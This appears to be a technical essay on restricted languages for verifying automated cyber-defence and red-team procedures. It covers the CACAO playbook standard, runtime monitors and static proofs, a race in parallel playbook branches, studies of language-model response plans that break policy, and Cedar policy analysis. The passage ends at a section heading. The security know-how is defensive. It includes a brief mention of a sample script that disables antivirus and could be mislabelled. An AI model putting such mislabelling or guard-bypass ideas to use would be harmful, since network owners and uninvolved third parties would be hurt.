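# Languages that make automated cyber defence and red-teaming verifiable by design

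## What it takes to verify a security procedure before it runs

Automated cyber defence is software that responds to an attack on a computer network without needing a person to carry out each step. It cuts an infected laptop off from the network, ends a stolen login session or restores a server from backup. Automated red-teaming is software that attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weak points before a criminal does. It scans servers, tries known exploits and uses each machine it breaks into as a base for reaching the next. Both kinds of software carry out a *procedure*, meaning a sequence of security actions with conditions and branches, on live systems.

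Defenders usually call their procedures playbooks. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes how organisations increasingly encode them in machine-readable formats so that security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) products can run them. The steps can be few and coarse. *AgentSOC* (2026), a design for running a security operations centre with AI agents, builds its responses from actions such as revoking a session, restricting privileges and quarantining access. It sends responses with a high projected business impact to a human analyst and starts the others as a dry run.

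That caution is reasonable, because a blunt action on the wrong target causes an outage. Microsoft's automatic device isolation blocks all of a machine's external connections except those that security services need. Microsoft lets it act only on verdicts that it keeps at 99% precision, which still allows about one isolation in a hundred to hit a healthy machine. It supports the feature only on workstations enrolled in Microsoft Defender. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOCpilot* that restoring a host before preserving the evidence can destroy it, and that isolating a production system without approval can interrupt the business. Delay is also risky, because it leaves the attacker active.

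The worst mistakes in red-teaming harm outsiders. The owner's permission covers only a *scope*, which is the set of systems the red team may test and the actions it may take. A supplier's server may be directly connected to the target, and an address that belonged to the target last month may belong to another company today. Running an exploit on either without permission is a break-in against someone who never agreed to the test.

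One response is to write these procedures in a restricted language, with rules that a program can check before or during the run, so that certain harmful actions cannot happen. How much such a check can guarantee depends on what the language leaves out and what the check assumes.

### Why the language has to leave things out

Most security scripts are written in general-purpose programming languages, and no algorithm can determine for every program in such a language whether it will ever isolate the main login server. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. If some programs behave in a certain way when they run and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does.

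No checker can always tell correctly whether a script will isolate the login server, because such a checker could solve the halting problem. For any program P that only calculates and touches no network, and any input x, a two-line script can run P on x and then isolate the server. The script isolates the server if and only if P finishes, so the checker would also determine whether any such program finishes on any input, which no algorithm can do.

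Rice's theorem still allows a checker that rejects every script it cannot prove harmless, though such a checker will also reject some harmless scripts. Another way around the theorem is to use a language in which nobody can write arbitrary programs.

A *domain-specific language* (DSL) is a small language for one kind of task, without the full capabilities of a general programming language. Three restrictions matter most for verifying security procedures. First, if every loop has a fixed bound and steps can't repeat in any other way, every procedure finishes as long as each of its actions does. Second, a fixed *action vocabulary* lists the actions a procedure may name, with the conditions and effects of each, so the checker can determine everything a step can change. Third, if the state, such as which hosts are isolated and who has approved what, is explicit and finite, the checker can go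 through the possible situations one by one. Including even one action that runs an arbitrary shell command removes these guarantees, because the command can be any program.

The language also needs a *formal semantics*, a mathematical definition of what each construct does. Without one, the checker may model two parallel branches as running in one order while the engine runs them in another, in which case the checker's proof does not apply to the procedure that actually runs.

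These restrictions can make checking fast. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI-agent workflows written as explicit graphs, in which each node is a step (a tool call, a routing decision, a human approval) and each edge is a permitted transition. To check whether a person always reviews a sensitive action, the tool deletes all the human-approval nodes and searches the rest of the graph from the entry point. If the search still reaches the sensitive action, the tool prints the path that avoids review. The search time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. Rules about order, such as "a review must come between these two actions", take a little longer to check. The tool turns the rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the steps one at a time, and then searches all reachable pairs of graph node and automaton state.

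The tool's checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 test workflows, 27% had a structural defect such as a dead end, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. The researchers built those workflows themselves, so the percentages show that the tool finds such faults but don't measure how common they are. The tool also doesn't examine what a language model writes when the workflow reaches its node.

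### Three different guarantees

People use the word "verified" for guarantees that differ a good deal in strength.

A language can rule out a harmful action by having no way to express it. If the vocabulary has no entry for wiping a disk, no procedure written in that language can wipe one. Individual procedures then don't need to be checked for that action, but the action is unavailable on every machine. Isolation is harmful on some machines and necessary on others, so removing it from the language is rarely an option.

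Alternatively, a proof can show that one particular procedure never reaches the bad action. Proving a property of a procedure or policy before it runs is called *static verification*. The proof covers every path through the procedure, including paths that no test took, but it has to be redone whenever the procedure changes.

Alternatively, a *runtime monitor* can check each action during the run and block a bad one before it executes. A monitor needs no advance analysis and uses current information, but it may interrupt a procedure halfway, for example when two servers are down and the step that would restore them has not yet run.

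The SOCpilot experiment shows that guaranteeing an incident response plan uses only listed actions does not guarantee that it follows the rules for using them. Barbieri and colleagues gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the records of 200 real incidents from a security operations centre in the financial sector and asked for response plans. The list had five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host, reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing address and restore a host. None of the 800 plans used an action outside the list, but 56% of them broke the *policy*, the rules that set which actions are allowed or denied and under what conditions. Adding the policy's text to the prompt did not reliably reduce violations. The share of plans that broke the policy fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude.

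A small deterministic program succeeded by checking each finished plan against the rules before any analyst would see it. It removed 466 actions that lacked approval (431 restorations and 35 isolations). Such a plan is a plain finite list, which is among the easiest things to check.

The result is limited because only the two rules about approval came into play. The released data contain no approval logs, so some of the 466 actions may have been acceptable in context. Barbieri and colleagues also report that the removals did not delete any steps the plans shared with the human analysts' response. But the analysts' records contain no restorations, so deleting 431 restorations could not have reduced this overlap. They also acknowledge that a plan can pass every rule and still be wrong for the incident.

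### What a monitor cannot enforce

A monitor's guarantee looks like the easiest of these to get, but its limits depend on whether the requirement is a safety property or a liveness property. A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as "the login server is never cut off", and a finite run is enough to show that a system has broken it. A *liveness property* is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "every infected host ends up in isolation".

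Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that check a run step by step and halt it when the next step would violate the policy. Such a monitor can use only the steps so far, and cannot compare the run with others the program might have produced. It cannot let a violation pass on the chance that later steps will correct it, because the run might end first. It must also reject any run it rejects within finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, so the monitor cannot enforce liveness. In the infected host example, however long the host has stayed online, the next step might still isolate it, so the monitor can never detect a violation, and halting the run would only guarantee that the host is never isolated.

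Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a rule that nobody may lose access to a service for more than ten minutes. This is a safety property because exceeding the limit is a definite violation, but a monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. A monitor can enforce the rule if the limit is counted in program steps instead of minutes.

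Later research showed that more powerful monitors, which can insert or suppress actions, enforce some properties beyond safety. Schneider also mentions that no monitor is needed if the program is instead proved to obey the policy before it runs.

A monitor can enforce a rule only if it sees every relevant step and the program cannot tamper with it. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may send no messages after reading a file. The rule blocks all such messages only if its author has identified every way of sending one, including those deep in the system. These preconditions concern the *trusted base*, meaning the software, hardware and people that must be right for a guarantee to hold. Static verification also has a trusted base, which for Agentproof includes the Python runtime, the code that extracts the graph and the assumption that the agent framework will run the graph as extracted.

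### Four hosts, worked through

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a proof of this kind works. It has a domain controller (dc), the server that checks logins and permissions on a Windows network, and three workstations (w1, w2 and w3). The vocabulary has two actions, isolate and release. The state consists only of the set I of hosts currently in isolation. Each of the four hosts is either in I or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states.

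An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. The owner of this network wants two invariants, that dc is never in I and that I never has more than two members. The first rules out the eight of the 16 states in which the controller is isolated. The second rules out one more, in which all three workstations are isolated. That leaves seven allowed states: one where I is empty, three with one workstation isolated and three with two.

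The rules for the two actions are as follows.

```
start:       I = {}
isolate(h):  if h ≠ dc and |I| ≤ 1,  then I becomes I ∪ {h}
             otherwise refuse, and I stays the same
release(h):  I becomes I − {h}
```

The condition after "if" is the guard, and |I| is the number of hosts in I. The claim is that no sequence of these actions leaves the seven allowed states, and the proof is by induction on the number of actions.

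At the start I is empty, so both invariants hold. Suppose they hold after n actions, and look at the next one.

- If it is isolate(h) and the guard accepts it, then h is not dc. Since dc was not in I before, it is not in I now. I had at most one member, so now it has at most two.
- If the guard refuses, I has not changed.
- If the action is release(h), I can only lose a member. That neither puts dc into I nor makes I larger.

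So both invariants hold after n + 1 actions, and therefore after any number of them. A computer could instead check every case, because seven allowed states and eight possible actions (two for each host) make only 56.

The proof does not depend on any particular procedure, so with the guard in place, no procedure can violate these two invariants, even if it is careless or written by an attacker. The engine has to evaluate the guard at every step, which makes the guard a runtime monitor. Without the guard, a static checker would have to examine each procedure separately. It would reject a procedure that isolates every infected host in turn, and give the run isolate(w1), isolate(w2), isolate(w3) as the counterexample. A language in which isolate accepts only workstations would rule out isolate(dc), but it would still allow those three steps.

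Both invariants are safety properties, and a procedure that does nothing satisfies them. If all three workstations carry ransomware, the guard keeps the third one online.

The procedure can still isolate the real domain controller if the inventory is wrong, because the guard compares names and the inventory links each name to a physical machine. If an administrator has swapped two entries, w1 may point to the domain controller and dc to an ordinary workstation. When an alert comes in for w1, the procedure calls isolate(w1). The guard accepts the call because w1 is not dc and I is empty. The new state, {w1}, is one of the seven, and the proof is still correct, but people can no longer log in because the real domain controller is isolated.

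The failure was in the *environment model*, the description of the real system that a proof relies on. The proof is about names. It assumes that the names match the machines, and checking the procedure cannot test that assumption. The rule for release also assumes that releasing a host always works. If the administrators need the domain controller to log in to their own console, release(w1) fails too.

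Something very similar happened at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, on 6 February 2025. An employee responding to a complaint about a phishing site hosted on R2, the company's storage service, disabled the R2 gateway instead of the site. All operations on R2 failed for 59 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), nobody had configured its abuse-handling system to recognise the company's own accounts and refuse to disable them. When engineers tried to switch the gateway back on, the tool for doing so was down because it depended on R2. The parallel covers only the missing label and the lack of a working way to undo the action, since a person took the action and nobody had claimed to have a proof.

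Several of Cloudflare's repairs correspond to devices already described. The company added a guard that refuses to disable services in internal accounts. It temporarily removed the disabling action from the reviewers' interface, which shrinks the vocabulary. It began work on requiring a second person's approval. It also set out to change how it creates internal accounts, so that protection would no longer depend on teams tagging them correctly. Only the last repair addresses the environment model, and it is the only one that would have helped in the four-host network, which already had the guard.

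Commercial defence products depend on the same kind of assumption. Microsoft lets customers exempt device groups from automatic containment, but the exemption protects a domain controller only if someone has put it in the right group.

The invariant itself may also be a bad idea. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that in more than 35% of cases the main machine spreading the ransomware is a domain controller. In those cases, a defence proven never to isolate the domain controller would leave the main source of the infection connected. Someone who understands the network and its attackers has to judge whether "never" is the right rule before anyone proves that the defence follows it.

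### What people have built security languages for

*120 Domain-Specific Languages for Security* (Krausz, Peldszus and colleagues, 2024) reviews 148 papers, published between 1997 and 2022, that describe 120 small languages for security. The largest group, 43 languages, deals with access control, which governs who may do what to which resource. Security requirements are the subject of 23 languages, and 23 control how secret data may flow through a program. There are 19 for cryptography, 17 for threat modelling and 9 for intrusion detection, and some languages belong to more than one group. The closest to a playbook language is probably AIDD, from 2015, a rule-based language for describing attacks and the responses to them.

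The evaluation of these languages is thin. Publications state some security guarantee for 40 of the 120 languages, though the survey elsewhere puts that count at 30. This inconsistency makes it hard to tell how many of the guarantees come with a formal proof, but 20 to 30 seems a fair reading, and most of those proofs concern cryptography or information flow. Among access control languages, the group closest to the problem of permitting and forbidding actions, 93% offer no guarantee. For 51 of the 120, nobody specified what kind of attacker the language is meant to withstand.

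There is even less evidence from use. Krausz and colleagues found no empirical evaluation for 44 languages and user studies for only seven. Fourteen have reported practical applications, including XACML, a widely used access-control standard. Two-thirds of the languages have no public repository or website.

There are almost no languages for red-teaming. Krausz and colleagues found none made specifically for writing security tests, though six of the languages play some part in testing. One of these, the test notation TTCN-3, is used to generate penetration tests from attack patterns. They suggest there may be little need for a dedicated language because testers still work mostly by hand. Their literature ends in 2022, and this explanation is no longer convincing once software runs the attacks.

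## The CACAO standard for incident response playbooks

CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is an open standard for security playbooks that organisations can share and software can run. OASIS, a standards body, approved version 2.0 on 27 November 2023. Many older playbooks exist only as prose or in one vendor's format, so a playbook written for one product doesn't run on another.

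The standard also covers red-teaming. One of its eight playbook types is the attack playbook, which can list the actions a red team should perform within the scope of a particular penetration test. But none of the playbook's top-level properties records that scope, so a checker can't tell whether the actions stay within it.

CACAO has some of the features that make a language checkable, since its steps have types and the links between them are explicit. But it has to work with whatever security tools the recipient owns, and it lets a step carry almost any command.

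### The parts of a playbook

A CACAO playbook is a JSON file, which is structured text made of named fields. Its core is a workflow of steps, each with its own identifier. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* defines eight types of step.

| Step type | What it does |
|---|---|
| start | marks where the playbook begins |
| end | marks where the playbook or one of its branches finishes |
| action | gives commands to an agent |
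| playbook-action | runs another playbook |
| parallel | starts two or more branches and waits for all of them |
| if-condition | tests a condition to choose a branch |
| while-condition | repeats a branch as long as a condition holds |
| switch-condition | chooses a branch by the value of a variable |

A step specifies the next step, or separate next steps for success and failure. What counts as success depends on the implementation. Variables hold information such as an address or a count, either for the whole playbook or for one step. Their values can change during the run unless the author declares them constant.

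An agent carries out commands, and a target is what the commands act on. An agent can be a person, a team, a firewall or a Linux machine. A playbook's author can use variables for the details of agents and targets, and then nobody knows which machine the playbook will affect until it runs.

CACAO predefines twelve types of command. One is a written instruction for a person. Three run shell commands (Bash, PowerShell and SSH), one sends a web request over HTTP, and one runs a Jupyter notebook, which can contain any program. Four hold queries or detection rules. Of the remaining two, one passes work to Caldera, a tool that simulates attacks, and the other to systems that accept OpenC2, a language for security commands. Implementers can add their own types.

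An author can also sign a playbook digitally. The signing software puts the file into a standard form, computes a short fingerprint (a hash) and signs the fingerprint with the author's private key. The recipient recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the playbook. Products can conform to the standard without supporting signatures.

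### A containment playbook, step by step

Suppose an alert reports malware on workstation w1 in the four-host network from the previous section. The owner forbids isolating the domain controller (dc) and allows at most two hosts to be isolated at once. The playbook below handles the alert and is written in a shortened notation. A real CACAO file would express the same structure in JSON with long random identifiers.

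```
variables   __host__    (comes from the alert, here "w1")
            __count__

begin       start           next: read
read        action          agent: isolation server
                            GET /isolated/count
                            put the answer in __count__, next: check
check       if-condition    __host__ is not "dc" and __count__ <= 1
                            true: isolate   false: ask   afterwards: finish
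isolate     action          agent: isolation server, timeout 60 seconds
                            POST /isolate?id=__host__
                            success: end-1   failure: report
report      action          agent: analyst on duty
                            "Isolation of __host__ failed", next: end-1
ask         action          agent: analyst on duty
                            "Decide what to do about __host__", next: end-2
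end-1       end             (of the true branch)
end-2       end             (of the false branch)
finish      end             (of the playbook)
```

The engine running the playbook first queries the isolation server, which can cut other machines off from the network, for the number of hosts in isolation. If there are none, the condition in `check` holds, because w1 is not the domain controller and 0 is at most 1, so the engine goes to `isolate` and sends the request. When the server confirms, the engine reaches `end-1`. Because `end-1` closes only the branch, the engine then returns to `check`, goes to the step listed under "afterwards" and finishes.

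If no confirmation arrives within 60 seconds, the engine treats the step as failed and notifies the analyst. But the server may have isolated w1 and its reply may have been lost. The analyst would then wrongly believe that w1 is still online, and nothing in the playbook would correct the error.

### What a checker can establish

Before this playbook runs, a program can check that all required fields are present and have the right type, that every link leads to an existing step, that each branch has its own end step and that the signature matches the contents. The graph search that Agentproof uses would also show that no path reaches `isolate` without passing through `check`.

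Such checks catch mistakes, including some in the standard itself. In OASIS's example of a switch step, four links refer to a step by an identifier that begins with "action", but the example lists that step under an identifier that begins with "end". Several other examples give a delay as text, although the standard defines it as an integer.

A schema check can't establish what a command does. OASIS illustrates PowerShell commands with a script that disables Windows Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, and the script is a valid value for its field. CACAO files store long scripts in an encoded form that people must decode to read. Nothing ensures that a command matches the label describing its purpose, so an author could label the Defender script "scan-system" and the file would still satisfy the schema.

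HTTP commands have the same problem. One OASIS example sends a firewall a request for `/v1/blockSystem?id=192.168.0.100`, and only someone who knows that firewall can say what `blockSystem` does. The same is true of `POST /isolate` in the playbook above. A checker can prove that the request comes after the condition, but not that the server isolates w1 and nothing else.

A signature doesn't help with any of this, because it shows only that nobody has changed the playbook since it was signed and, if the certificate has been verified, who signed it. An attacker can sign a malicious playbook and enclose their own certificate, so OASIS tells implementers to verify any certificate that arrives inside a playbook.

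A correct check of a playbook can go out of date if the playbook calls another one. A playbook-action step can specify which version of the other playbook to run, but if it doesn't, the engine may use the latest version it has. Someone can then change the inner playbook after a reviewer has approved the outer one, without changing the outer file or its signature. While-condition steps can repeat without limit, so a checker also can't assume that a playbook containing one will finish.

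OpenC2 comes closer to a fixed action vocabulary. Each command pairs a named action with a typed target. In the OpenC2 example in the CACAO standard, the action is `deny` and the target is an `ipv4_connection`, with separate fields for the protocol and for the address and port at each end. A checker can use those fields to reject any command that would block traffic to the domain controller's address, without needing details of the firewall that will receive the command.

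A product can conform to CACAO while supporting only some of its command types, so a cautious organisation could accept only playbooks whose steps contain OpenC2 commands or instructions for people. It would lose automatic control of every tool that doesn't accept OpenC2. It would still need rules about when each action is allowed, because a command like "deny this connection" doesn't include a condition like "unless two hosts are already in isolation". Policy languages such as Cedar are designed for writing such rules.

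### The race between parallel branches

The proof for the four-host network treated the guard and the isolation as a single action. The playbook above uses three steps, which read the count, compare it with the limit and isolate the host. Another run of the playbook can change the count between the first step and the last.

Suppose w1 is already isolated and alerts arrive for w2 and w3. A parallel step starts two branches, each running the containment playbook for one of the two alerted hosts.

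| Moment | Branch for w2 | Branch for w3 | In isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the count: 1 | | w1 |
| 2 | | reads the count: 1 | w1 |
| 3 | 1 is within the limit, isolates w2 | | w1, w2 |
| 4 | | 1 is within the limit, isolates w3 | w1, w2, w3 |

Each branch isolated its host only after the guard passed, but the network still ended up with three hosts in isolation. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on the order in which the branches' steps run. The two reads and two isolations can occur in six orders, and four of them break the limit. The limit holds only if one branch finishes before the other reads the count.

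Testing may not reveal the problem. OASIS lets each implementation define parallel execution, and an engine that can't run branches in parallel may run them sequentially if the desired outcome is the same. This playbook would pass every test on such an engine, but could then isolate three hosts at another organisation whose engine runs branches in parallel.

The remedy is to make the check and the isolation atomic, so that nothing else can happen between them. None of CACAO's step types is a lock, so the isolation server has to do this itself. It would receive the request "isolate w3 unless two hosts are already in isolation" and finish handling it before starting on any other. By the time the server handled the second request, two hosts would already be in isolation, so it would refuse. HTTP's related `If-Match` header tells a server to act only if a record is unchanged since the sender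 read it. A CACAO command can include that header, but it only works if the server supports it. Avoiding parallel steps would not be enough, since two alerts can start two runs of the playbook at the same moment.

A *model checker*, a program that explores every state a system can reach, would find the race before anyone ran the playbook. A state consists of which hosts are isolated, how far each branch has got and what count it has read. If each branch makes two moves (read the count, then either isolate the host or give up), the model has 13 reachable states. One of them has three hosts in isolation, which breaks the limit, and the checker would print a sequence like the one in the table as its counterexample. If each branch instead makes a single atomic move, the model has only five reachable states and none breaks the limit.

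Somebody has to write that model, including the assumption that `POST /isolate` adds exactly one host to the set. CACAO describes its steps in prose and has no formal semantics, so they also have to decide which orders of steps are possible, and the safe choice is to allow every order.

Formal work on BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a related and widely used standard for drawing workflows, might help. Computer scientists have translated parts of BPMN into Petri nets, a mathematical model of concurrent processes that software can analyse. In *Reviewing BPMN as a Modeling Notation for CACAO Security Playbooks*, Zych, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2023) worked out how to represent each CACAO construct in BPMN. The mapping works for its intended purpose of making playbooks easier to draw and read.

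Translation to BPMN is less suitable for proofs, because several CACAO constructs can be translated in more than one way. A parallel step in CACAO splits the workflow, waits until every branch has reached its own end step and then returns to the parallel step, whereas BPMN uses a symbol that can both split and rejoin paths. A proof about one BPMN version of a playbook would therefore apply to the playbook only if everybody agreed on that translation. The proof would also have to track variables, because an analysis that treats every condition as a free choice can't distinguish the playbook with the race from the one with the atomic check.

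### Converting old playbooks with language models

Moving existing playbooks into CACAO by hand is slow and error-prone. In *From Legacy to Standard*, Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They took 40 vendor playbooks (20 from Phantom, 10 from Fortinet and 10 from Demisto) and translated ten by hand as a reference. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably make fewer errors.

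The researchers divided the translation into four tasks: extract the general information, list the steps, fill in the details of each step and collect the variables. A schema checker then counted the errors in the result. Asking for the whole translation at once tripled the number of errors. Better prompts, with excerpts from the CACAO specification among other things, cut GPT-4o's errors by 84%. When the researchers gave the two OpenAI models their error messages and let them retry up to five times, almost no errors remained.

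However, the researchers had altered the checker to ignore agents, targets and commands, because their system didn't translate them. Those parts determine what a playbook does to a network. A translation with no errors was therefore a correct outline, but somebody still had to fill in the actions. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues acknowledge this, though they also describe a workflow in which converted playbooks go straight into a SOAR product and can be run immediately. That would be reasonable only once the system translated commands too, and even then the schema check would not test what the commands do.

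The researchers checked whether the translations preserved the order of steps by comparing them with the manual versions using graph edit distance. This is the number of steps and links that must be added, deleted or changed to turn one workflow into the other, scaled so that 0 means identical. GPT-4o averaged about 0.15, which is about six changes for a playbook with ten steps and eleven links.

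The average can hide the most serious mistakes. If a translation swapped the "true" and "false" links of the guard in the containment playbook, the engine would isolate hosts precisely when it shouldn't. In a playbook with ten steps and eleven links, the swap would count as two changes and score about 0.05, much better than GPT-4o's average.

Correcting the format sometimes made the content worse. Repeated attempts left the order of steps intact, but the accuracy of the general information fell by as much as 19% for GPT-4o in one configuration. A model that must fill a required field can invent a plausible value, and the schema checker will accept it. The sample was small, and all 40 playbooks were already structured files, so the study doesn't show how well models would convert the free-text documents that many organisations still use.

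### Response plans that a model writes during an incident

A language model can also plan the response itself during the incident. *AgentSOC* puts several filters between the model and the network. The model proposes explanations of an alert, and a second component checks each one against a graph of the network and its user privileges and discards any that are impossible on that network. A third component ranks the possible responses by a weighted score, which in the published test was 0.7 times the expected containment minus 0.3 times the expected business impact.

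The test covered a single case, an unusual login from a finance workstation to a database server. It drew on 5,000 login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the network was an artificial graph of 50 nodes. Isolating the workstation scored highest, at 0.599, while disabling the user's account scored 0.498 and monitoring alone scored 0.105. The process took about half a second, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4. The system ran only in dry-run mode, so no response took effect.

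*AgentSOC* offers no formal guarantee, and its score can't provide one because it trades harm off against benefit. If both scales run from 0 to 1, as the published figures suggest, an action with perfect containment and the worst possible business impact scores 0.4, well above the score for only watching. A separate rule is meant to prevent that action by sending high-impact plans to an analyst, but it relies on impact estimates that the paper describes as simplified. The filter for impossible explanations has a similar weakness, because it relies on a graph that might be incomplete in a real company. It discarded the only innocent explanation, a misconfiguration, because the graph contained no service or task linked to that user.

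*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) proves a narrower result than its title suggests. It defines a hallucinated action as one that doesn't reduce the expected time left to complete the task, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist is an example.

At each stage the model proposes several actions and predicts how much time would remain after each one. The system then measures how far the predictions agree:

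```
consistency = exp(−β × average squared distance of the predictions from their mean)
```

The constant β sets how much disagreement between predictions lowers the consistency. With β = 0.1, predictions of 8, 10 and 12 hours give a consistency of about 0.77, and predictions of 2, 10 and 18 hours give about 0.01. If the consistency is above a threshold, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and either tries the action on a virtual copy of the network or asks an expert. It then gives the result to the model before asking it again.

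The threshold comes from past cases in which the system's preferred action was a hallucination. If there are 19 such cases and the operator wants a limit of 10%, the method sets the threshold at the 18th lowest of their consistency values. The value for a new hallucinated case from the same distribution is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions relative to the old ones. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two positions, a chance of 2 in 20, or 10%.

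The guarantee is that when the preferred action is hallucinated, the system carries it out at most 10% of the time. Hallucinations can still make up more than 10% of the actions carried out. If 50 of 100 preferred actions were hallucinated, about five of those could get through. If the system also abstained on 40 of the 50 sound actions, it would carry out 15 actions, a third of them hallucinated.

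The proof also assumes that the old cases and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, and an attacker who uses a new method can break that assumption. The bound applies to one set of proposals, but the system keeps requesting new sets until one passes. If three sets were hallucinated and independent of one another, the chance that at least one passed could reach 27%. Hammar and colleagues separately bound how much the system loses while it learns from feedback, but they assume that the model chooses each action with the true probability that it is the best one, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

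In experiments on four public datasets of incidents, the method shortened recovery times by up to 30% compared with frontier models such as OpenAI o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a faster recovery can still be unsafe. Under this definition of hallucination, a restoration that destroys evidence doesn't count as one if it speeds up recovery. Hammar and colleagues note that operators can build constraints, such as keeping a service available, into the consistency measure. A defender could also put a guard, like the one in the four-host network, between the planner and the isolation server.

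## The Cedar policy language and its proofs

The guard in a CACAO playbook protects only that playbook. Another playbook that sends `POST /isolate` without the guard can still cut off the domain controller. A policy language puts such limits in one place, outside the playbooks. Cedar is an open-source policy language developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Before a program does something sensitive, it sends a request to Cedar's authorisation engine, which allows or denies it. The engine works as a runtime monitor as long as the program always sends these requests and follows the decisions. Cedar's rules are simple enough that a solver can check how they apply to every possible request before anyone relies on them.

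### Requests and rules

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) divides a request into four parts. The *principal* is whoever wants to act, the *action* is what they want to do, the *resource* is what they want to act on, and the *context* holds other facts about the request, such as the time. Each principal, action and resource has a type and a name, as in `Server::"dc"`. The application also gives the engine data on their attributes and the groups they belong to.

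Every rule either permits or forbids. These two cover a response agent on the four-host network:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"responder",
        action == Action::"isolate", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"isolate", resource)
when { resource.critical };
```

The permit rule lets the agent isolate any machine, and the forbid rule stops anyone from isolating a critical one. The engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, so it denies any request that no rule covers. If the agent asks to isolate the domain controller and the store marks that machine as critical, both rules apply and the engine denies the request. The order of the rules makes no difference, so an administrator can add a forbid rule without reading all the existing permit rules.

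This scheme is weak when a rule causes an error, because the engine ignores that rule and decides by the others. For example, if the domain controller has no entry in the store, the engine can't look up `resource.critical`, so it ignores the forbid rule, and the permit rule lets the agent isolate the domain controller. Writing the limit into the permit rule, as `when { !resource.critical }`, is safer because the same error then removes the permission.

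Cedar's validator catches many errors in advance by checking the rules against a *schema*, a file that declares the types, their attributes and which actions apply to which types. It would reject a misspelling such as `resource.critcal`, but it can't detect that the store will lack an entry for a particular machine.

### How a rule becomes a formula

Cedar's designers left out features that would stop a solver from giving a definite answer. Rules have no general loops, can't change any data and can't contact other systems. They can multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable. They can test whether a set contains something but can't pick out an element by its position.

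Cedar is less expressive than Rego, a popular alternative, so that a tool can check whether two policies allow the same requests. Rego builds on Datalog, a logic programming language with recursive rules, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. Someone who rewrites a Rego policy therefore can't count on a tool to confirm that the new version allows the same requests as the old one.

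The tool is a compiler that translates Cedar rules into formulas for a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Given a formula about numbers, strings and sets, the solver either returns values that make it true or reports that none exist. The translation represents the parts of the request as unknowns and the data store as a set of unknown functions that give each entity its attributes and groups. One formula therefore covers every request and every data store that fit the schema.

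Groups made the translation difficult. A group can contain other groups but not itself, even indirectly. If the formula leaves out this restriction, the solver may report a problem in which group A belongs to group B and group B belongs to group A, which is impossible. Stating the restriction for all groups would need the quantifier "for every", and then the solver might run out of time or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues noticed that each rule refers to only a limited number of entities. Their compiler states the restriction for those entities alone, and they proved that this is enough.

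Whether two policies differ is always decidable with the resulting analysis. If they do differ, the solver will find a difference, and any difference it finds could really occur.

### Two versions of an isolation rule

Suppose the schema has separate types for workstations and servers and lets an agent ask to isolate either. The context gives the severity of the alert as a whole number and records whether it involves ransomware. The network's owner starts with this rule:

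```
// version 1
permit (principal == Agent::"responder",
        action == Action::"isolate", resource)
when { resource is Workstation && context.severity >= 7 };
```

Later the owner wants the agent to isolate a workstation with ransomware whatever the severity, and a colleague changes the last line:

```
// version 2
when { resource is Workstation && context.severity >= 7
       || context.ransomware };
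```

Cedar applies `&&` (and) before `||` (or), so the new line's condition is true for any machine with ransomware, an error that is easy to miss when reading the line. The solver searches for a request that version 2 allows and version 1 doesn't. Let W mean that the resource is a workstation, r mean that there is ransomware, and s be the severity.

```
version 1:      W ∧ (s ≥ 7)
version 2:      (W ∧ (s ≥ 7)) ∨ r
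newly allowed:  [(W ∧ (s ≥ 7)) ∨ r] ∧ ¬(W ∧ (s ≥ 7))
             =  r ∧ ¬(W ∧ (s ≥ 7))
```

The analysis treats each resource type separately. For workstations W is true, and the last line becomes "ransomware and severity below 7", which is the change the owner wanted. For servers W is false, and the line becomes just "ransomware". The solver can make that true, so it returns a counterexample such as this one:

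```
principal   Agent::"responder"
action      Action::"isolate"
resource    Server::"dc"
context     severity 0, ransomware true
```

Brackets around the two alert conditions repair the rule. The formula for servers then has no solution, which proves that the change gives the agent no new power over any server. A comparison tool for Cedar presents such results as a table, which here would look like this:

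| Resource type | Version 2 compared with version 1 | Repaired version compared with version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | more permissive | more permissive |
| Server | more permissive | equivalent |

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example from retail. A rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and someone then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule now permits the discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, even though it looks stricter.

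Such checks are fast. Cutler and colleagues measured an average of 75 milliseconds to translate and solve one on three example applications. But each result holds only for the schema used in the check. In one test, they replaced two rules that each named one action with a single rule that covers both actions and any others grouped under them. The two versions are equivalent until someone adds an action to one of those groups. For example, if an administrator later placed "isolate a whole subnet" under "isolate", an old proof of equivalence would no longer apply.

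### The model in Lean and the code in Rust

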